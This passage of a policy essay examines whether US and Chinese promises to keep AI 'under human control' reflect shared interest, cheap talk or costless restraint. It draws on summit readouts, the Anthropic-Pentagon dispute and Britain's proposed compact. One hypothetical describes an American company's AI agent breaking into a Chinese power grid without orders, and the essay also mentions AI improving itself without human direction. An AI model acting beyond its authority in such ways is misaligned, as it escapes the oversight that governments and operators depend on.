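China's readout of the Washington summit, which Lonergan also quotes, said the two countries could continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that "AI must be kept under human control". This is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer, because it doesn't say which people should have control, over which systems, or what they must be able to do. Lonergan observes that China sees AI as a danger to the regime and the Communist Party as well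 as to international security. In Beijing, "human control" could therefore partly mean the Party's control over AI at home, which needs no agreement with Washington.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached a more specific agreement that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called this one of the trip's major achievements.

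China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view of what they should do, but elsewhere it explicitly reports that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship.

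| Summit | American account | Chinese account | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and an incident channel | The dialogue can continue, and "AI must be kept under human control" | What counts as an incident, and what control requires |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent) | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi) | A Chinese statement about military decisions, and a definition of "involved" |

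Both accounts can be true, because governments choose what to put in a readout and Xi's broad phrase would cover military AI. But the only source for the specific promise is a television interview with Bessent, who runs the US Treasury, not the armed forces that would have to keep it.

Trump's own description was weaker. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that he said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC they had at least minimum guardrails in mind but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says that the Chinese foreign ministry recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence",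 but described no mechanism. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview. He began with "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If the promise covered every military decision, warships could no longer let their defences shoot down missiles automatically, which neither government is likely to have accepted. If it covers only the launch of major operations, a president could order an attack and leave every later choice of target to autonomous drones.

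"Involved" is just as vague, and could mean anything from approving each strike to only setting the objective. None of Bessent's versions covers the use of AI to develop better AI, where an uncontrolled system could do the most harm.

On the same day as the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration. In the full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but mention neither AI nor human control. The declaration was an obvious place to repeat the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons and extend it to Russia. The leaders may have disagreed about doing so, or nobody may have proposed it.

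### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan describes the steps agreed in September as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding and help rivals communicate and be more transparent with each other. Such measures are meant to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from turning into a conflict. Unlike arms control, they don't limit what states may have or do. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and that they include no verification or enforcement.

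Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. China has to decide whether this intrusion from the United States is an attack. If the US government quickly calls to say that the agent acted without orders and that engineers are shutting it down, China has a reason to wait, although a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The call is more persuasive if the US government has reported embarrassing failures before, if it gives details that Chinese engineers can check, and if the intrusion then stops.

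Such a channel is useful in almost any of the games. Even two states determined to race would rather not fight a war over an accident, and the channel doesn't slow either of them down. Agreeing to one is therefore little evidence of how the two governments rank mutual restraint in AI development against winning. The channel would matter more if it changed what each side believes about the other. In an assurance game, years of honest reports could give each state some of the trust it needs to keep its own oversight.

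In a more developed example from the Cold War, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev welcomed a 1987 agreement to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The nuclear dialogue announced in Shenzhen, by contrast, has no date, venue or agenda. The AI dialogue had a deadline, but neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions whether the talks had taken place.

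### Evidence of a race

Both governments also say they want to lead. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, makes AI central to an effort to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". At APEC, Xi called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

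Like Alibaba's plans, these statements show ambition but are weak evidence that either government would loosen oversight. Trump's APEC speech is more relevant because he rejected restraint as a policy. According to IANS, he said that AI had "some bad elements" needing careful management, but that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation". He said this on the same day he met Xi and agreed that guardrails were good.

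Washington was also trying to slow China's progress in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

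Bessent presumably meant to reassure his audience that the rivalry would not undermine the agreement. But an agreement kept separate from competition also does not restrain it, and most of the danger at issue comes from competition.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American conduct at home is a harder test, because a promise there can have immediate consequences. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

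On 25 September 2026, hours before the White House published its account of the Washington summit, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

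The dispute doesn't prove that the Pentagon wants weapons without human control, although that may be true. A government could intend to keep people in charge and still refuse to let a supplier decide how it fights. It might fear that a company could change or withdraw a model during a war. The court ruled on the designation, not on whether autonomous weapons are wise.

The case shows that the government would not accept a binding limit on autonomous weapons from an American company, which could have sought to enforce it in an American court, a remedy Beijing does not have. A Chinese official who compares the case with Bessent's promise has good reason to ask whether the promise covers ordinary weapons at all. If it covers only the launching of major operations, it is consistent with the Pentagon's position.

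### The companies' proposal and the White House Accord

Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments to slow down that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September. Amodei proposed that companies coordinate a slower pace, while Altman wanted a one-page agreement between Trump and Xi. According to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting.

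Trump publicly rejected a slowdown before Xi arrived, which is the best available evidence of how the White House sees the AI race. His rejection fits a prisoner's dilemma, or even a belief that racing is better for America than mutual restraint. A president who thought he was in an assurance game would want to know whether Xi would slow down too, but he might not ask if he thought that China would cheat, that nobody could verify a deal, and that asking would only make him look weak. Trump's public remarks don't show which of these he believed.

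Xi's position is also unclear. Trump said China, too, wanted to leave AI where it was. If so, Beijing's talk of human control did not include a request to slow down. But only Trump attributed that view to China, and he had an interest in doing so. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared international governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. That call doesn't commit China to any particular limit on its own laboratories.

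Four days after the Washington summit's results came out, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

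The Accord suggests that the US government cares about more than speed. Under it, the United States asks for some oversight without waiting for China to do the same, as a state would in a harmony game. This is probably because an audit takes little time and can prevent expensive failures. The Accord is much weaker evidence that Washington would accept a check that delayed a major training run by months. Whether it would depends partly on the standards due in January. They will slow nobody down if they only require companies to document their procedures, but if they let reviewers stop a training run, the United States will have unilaterally accepted a real risk of delay.

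### Burnham's call

Britain has gone further in its public statements than the United States or China. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

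Britain's proposal addresses self-improving AI, which Trump and Xi left out. Self-improving AI concerns how laboratories work, so a serious compact on it would have to constrain the part of the race where speed may matter most. Britain also gives up less by proposing this than the United States or China would, because it is not a leading contender to build the most powerful AI. A country that expects to come third or lower has good reason to want the leaders to be careful, whatever incentives the leaders themselves face.

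Burnham's domestic policy is therefore more informative. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A government that considered oversight worthwhile regardless of what others did could legislate first. A state in an assurance game would wait for others, but so would a state that liked the principle and wanted to postpone the burden of applying it. Britain can still be useful as a host, because neither Washington nor Beijing would appear to concede to the other by accepting a proposal from London.

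### Shared interest, cheap talk or restraint that costs nothing

The most hopeful reading of this record is that the governments share a real interest in human control and are slowly extending it. The promise covered nuclear weapons in 2024 and, if Bessent is right, major military operations in 2026. It also survived a change of president, although Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. China had already warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and the "escalation of conflicts".

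This reading does not easily explain what the agreements leave out. They extend to more kinds of military decision, but not to AI research or to any rule that would slow either country down. Two governments that deeply feared losing control of AI would probably start with the laboratories. They might still fail to reach a deal because verification is so difficult, so the lack of a deal does not disprove a broader shared interest.

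A more cynical reading is that the governments would have made these promises whatever they planned to do. Officials had reasons to present Shenzhen as a success. Reuters describes a trip with few tangible results, soon after Trump's party had lost control of Congress. Croucher gives a discouraging precedent. In January 2022, the leaders of five nuclear powers declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, and 52 days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Still, Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, and the leaders had not promised to avoid threats or conventional war.

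The third reading fits the record best. On this view, the governments mean what they say but agree to restraint only where they give up almost nothing. Neither Trump nor Xi wants software to start a war without him, so each would leave that decision to humans even if the other did not. An incident channel requires little and may prevent a disaster. By contrast, a country that accepts a binding limit on autonomous weapons could lose lives in battle, and one that slows its AI research could lose its lead. Washington refused such a limit when Anthropic asked for it and refused a slowdown when company leaders proposed one.

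This also makes the agreements less trivial than they look. If each state would keep humans in charge of starting a war anyway, the promise is easy to keep without inspections, and making it may calm the other side in a crisis. The promise is still only weak evidence about AI research, though some people hope that easy agreements will lead to harder ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made that argument about trade in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), saying that both sides may start with something relatively easy, which "can also build more mutual trust". But Chen was explaining why they might begin with farm products and leave AI and chips for later.

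### What later conduct would reveal

An example with invented numbers shows why the statements so far are weak evidence for any of the three readings. Suppose an observer at first considers the readings equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of governments promising to keep people in charge of major military operations is 80 percent if they have a broad shared interest, 60 percent if they are engaged in empty talk, and 90 percent if they agree only where restraint requires no sacrifice. After the promise, the observer's confidence in a broad shared interest rises from 33 to just 35 percent.

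Now suppose the chance that they also agree to let human reviewers delay large training runs is 30 percent if they have a broad shared interest and 2 percent on either of the other readings. An agreement would raise the observer's confidence in that shared interest to 89 percent. Failure to agree would lower it only to 28 percent, because even governments that want such a deal often fail to get one.

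Other conduct would also help to tell the readings apart:

| Later conduct | Reading it would support |
|---|---|
| Both accept a limit that makes their attack weapons or AI research slower | A broad shared interest |
| One reports a serious failure of its own AI before the other discovers it | A broad shared interest, if it does so repeatedly |
| China publishes the promise about military decisions in its own words | Either kind of sincere agreement, rather than cheap talk |
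| Talks continue for years but never reach weapons or laboratories | Agreement only where restraint costs nothing |
| One lets AI start a major military operation without human approval | Cheap talk |

Some of these signs would be hard for outsiders to see. They may never learn whether a person approved an operation, and a government could report secretly through the incident channel. A secret report would still change what the other government believes.

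Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text that defined "involved" and "major" would show that both governments accept the promise Bessent described, but not that they are willing to accept the disadvantages of keeping it. The American standards due in January may be better evidence of that willingness, because they will show how much delay Washington is prepared to impose on its own companies before China has promised anything.
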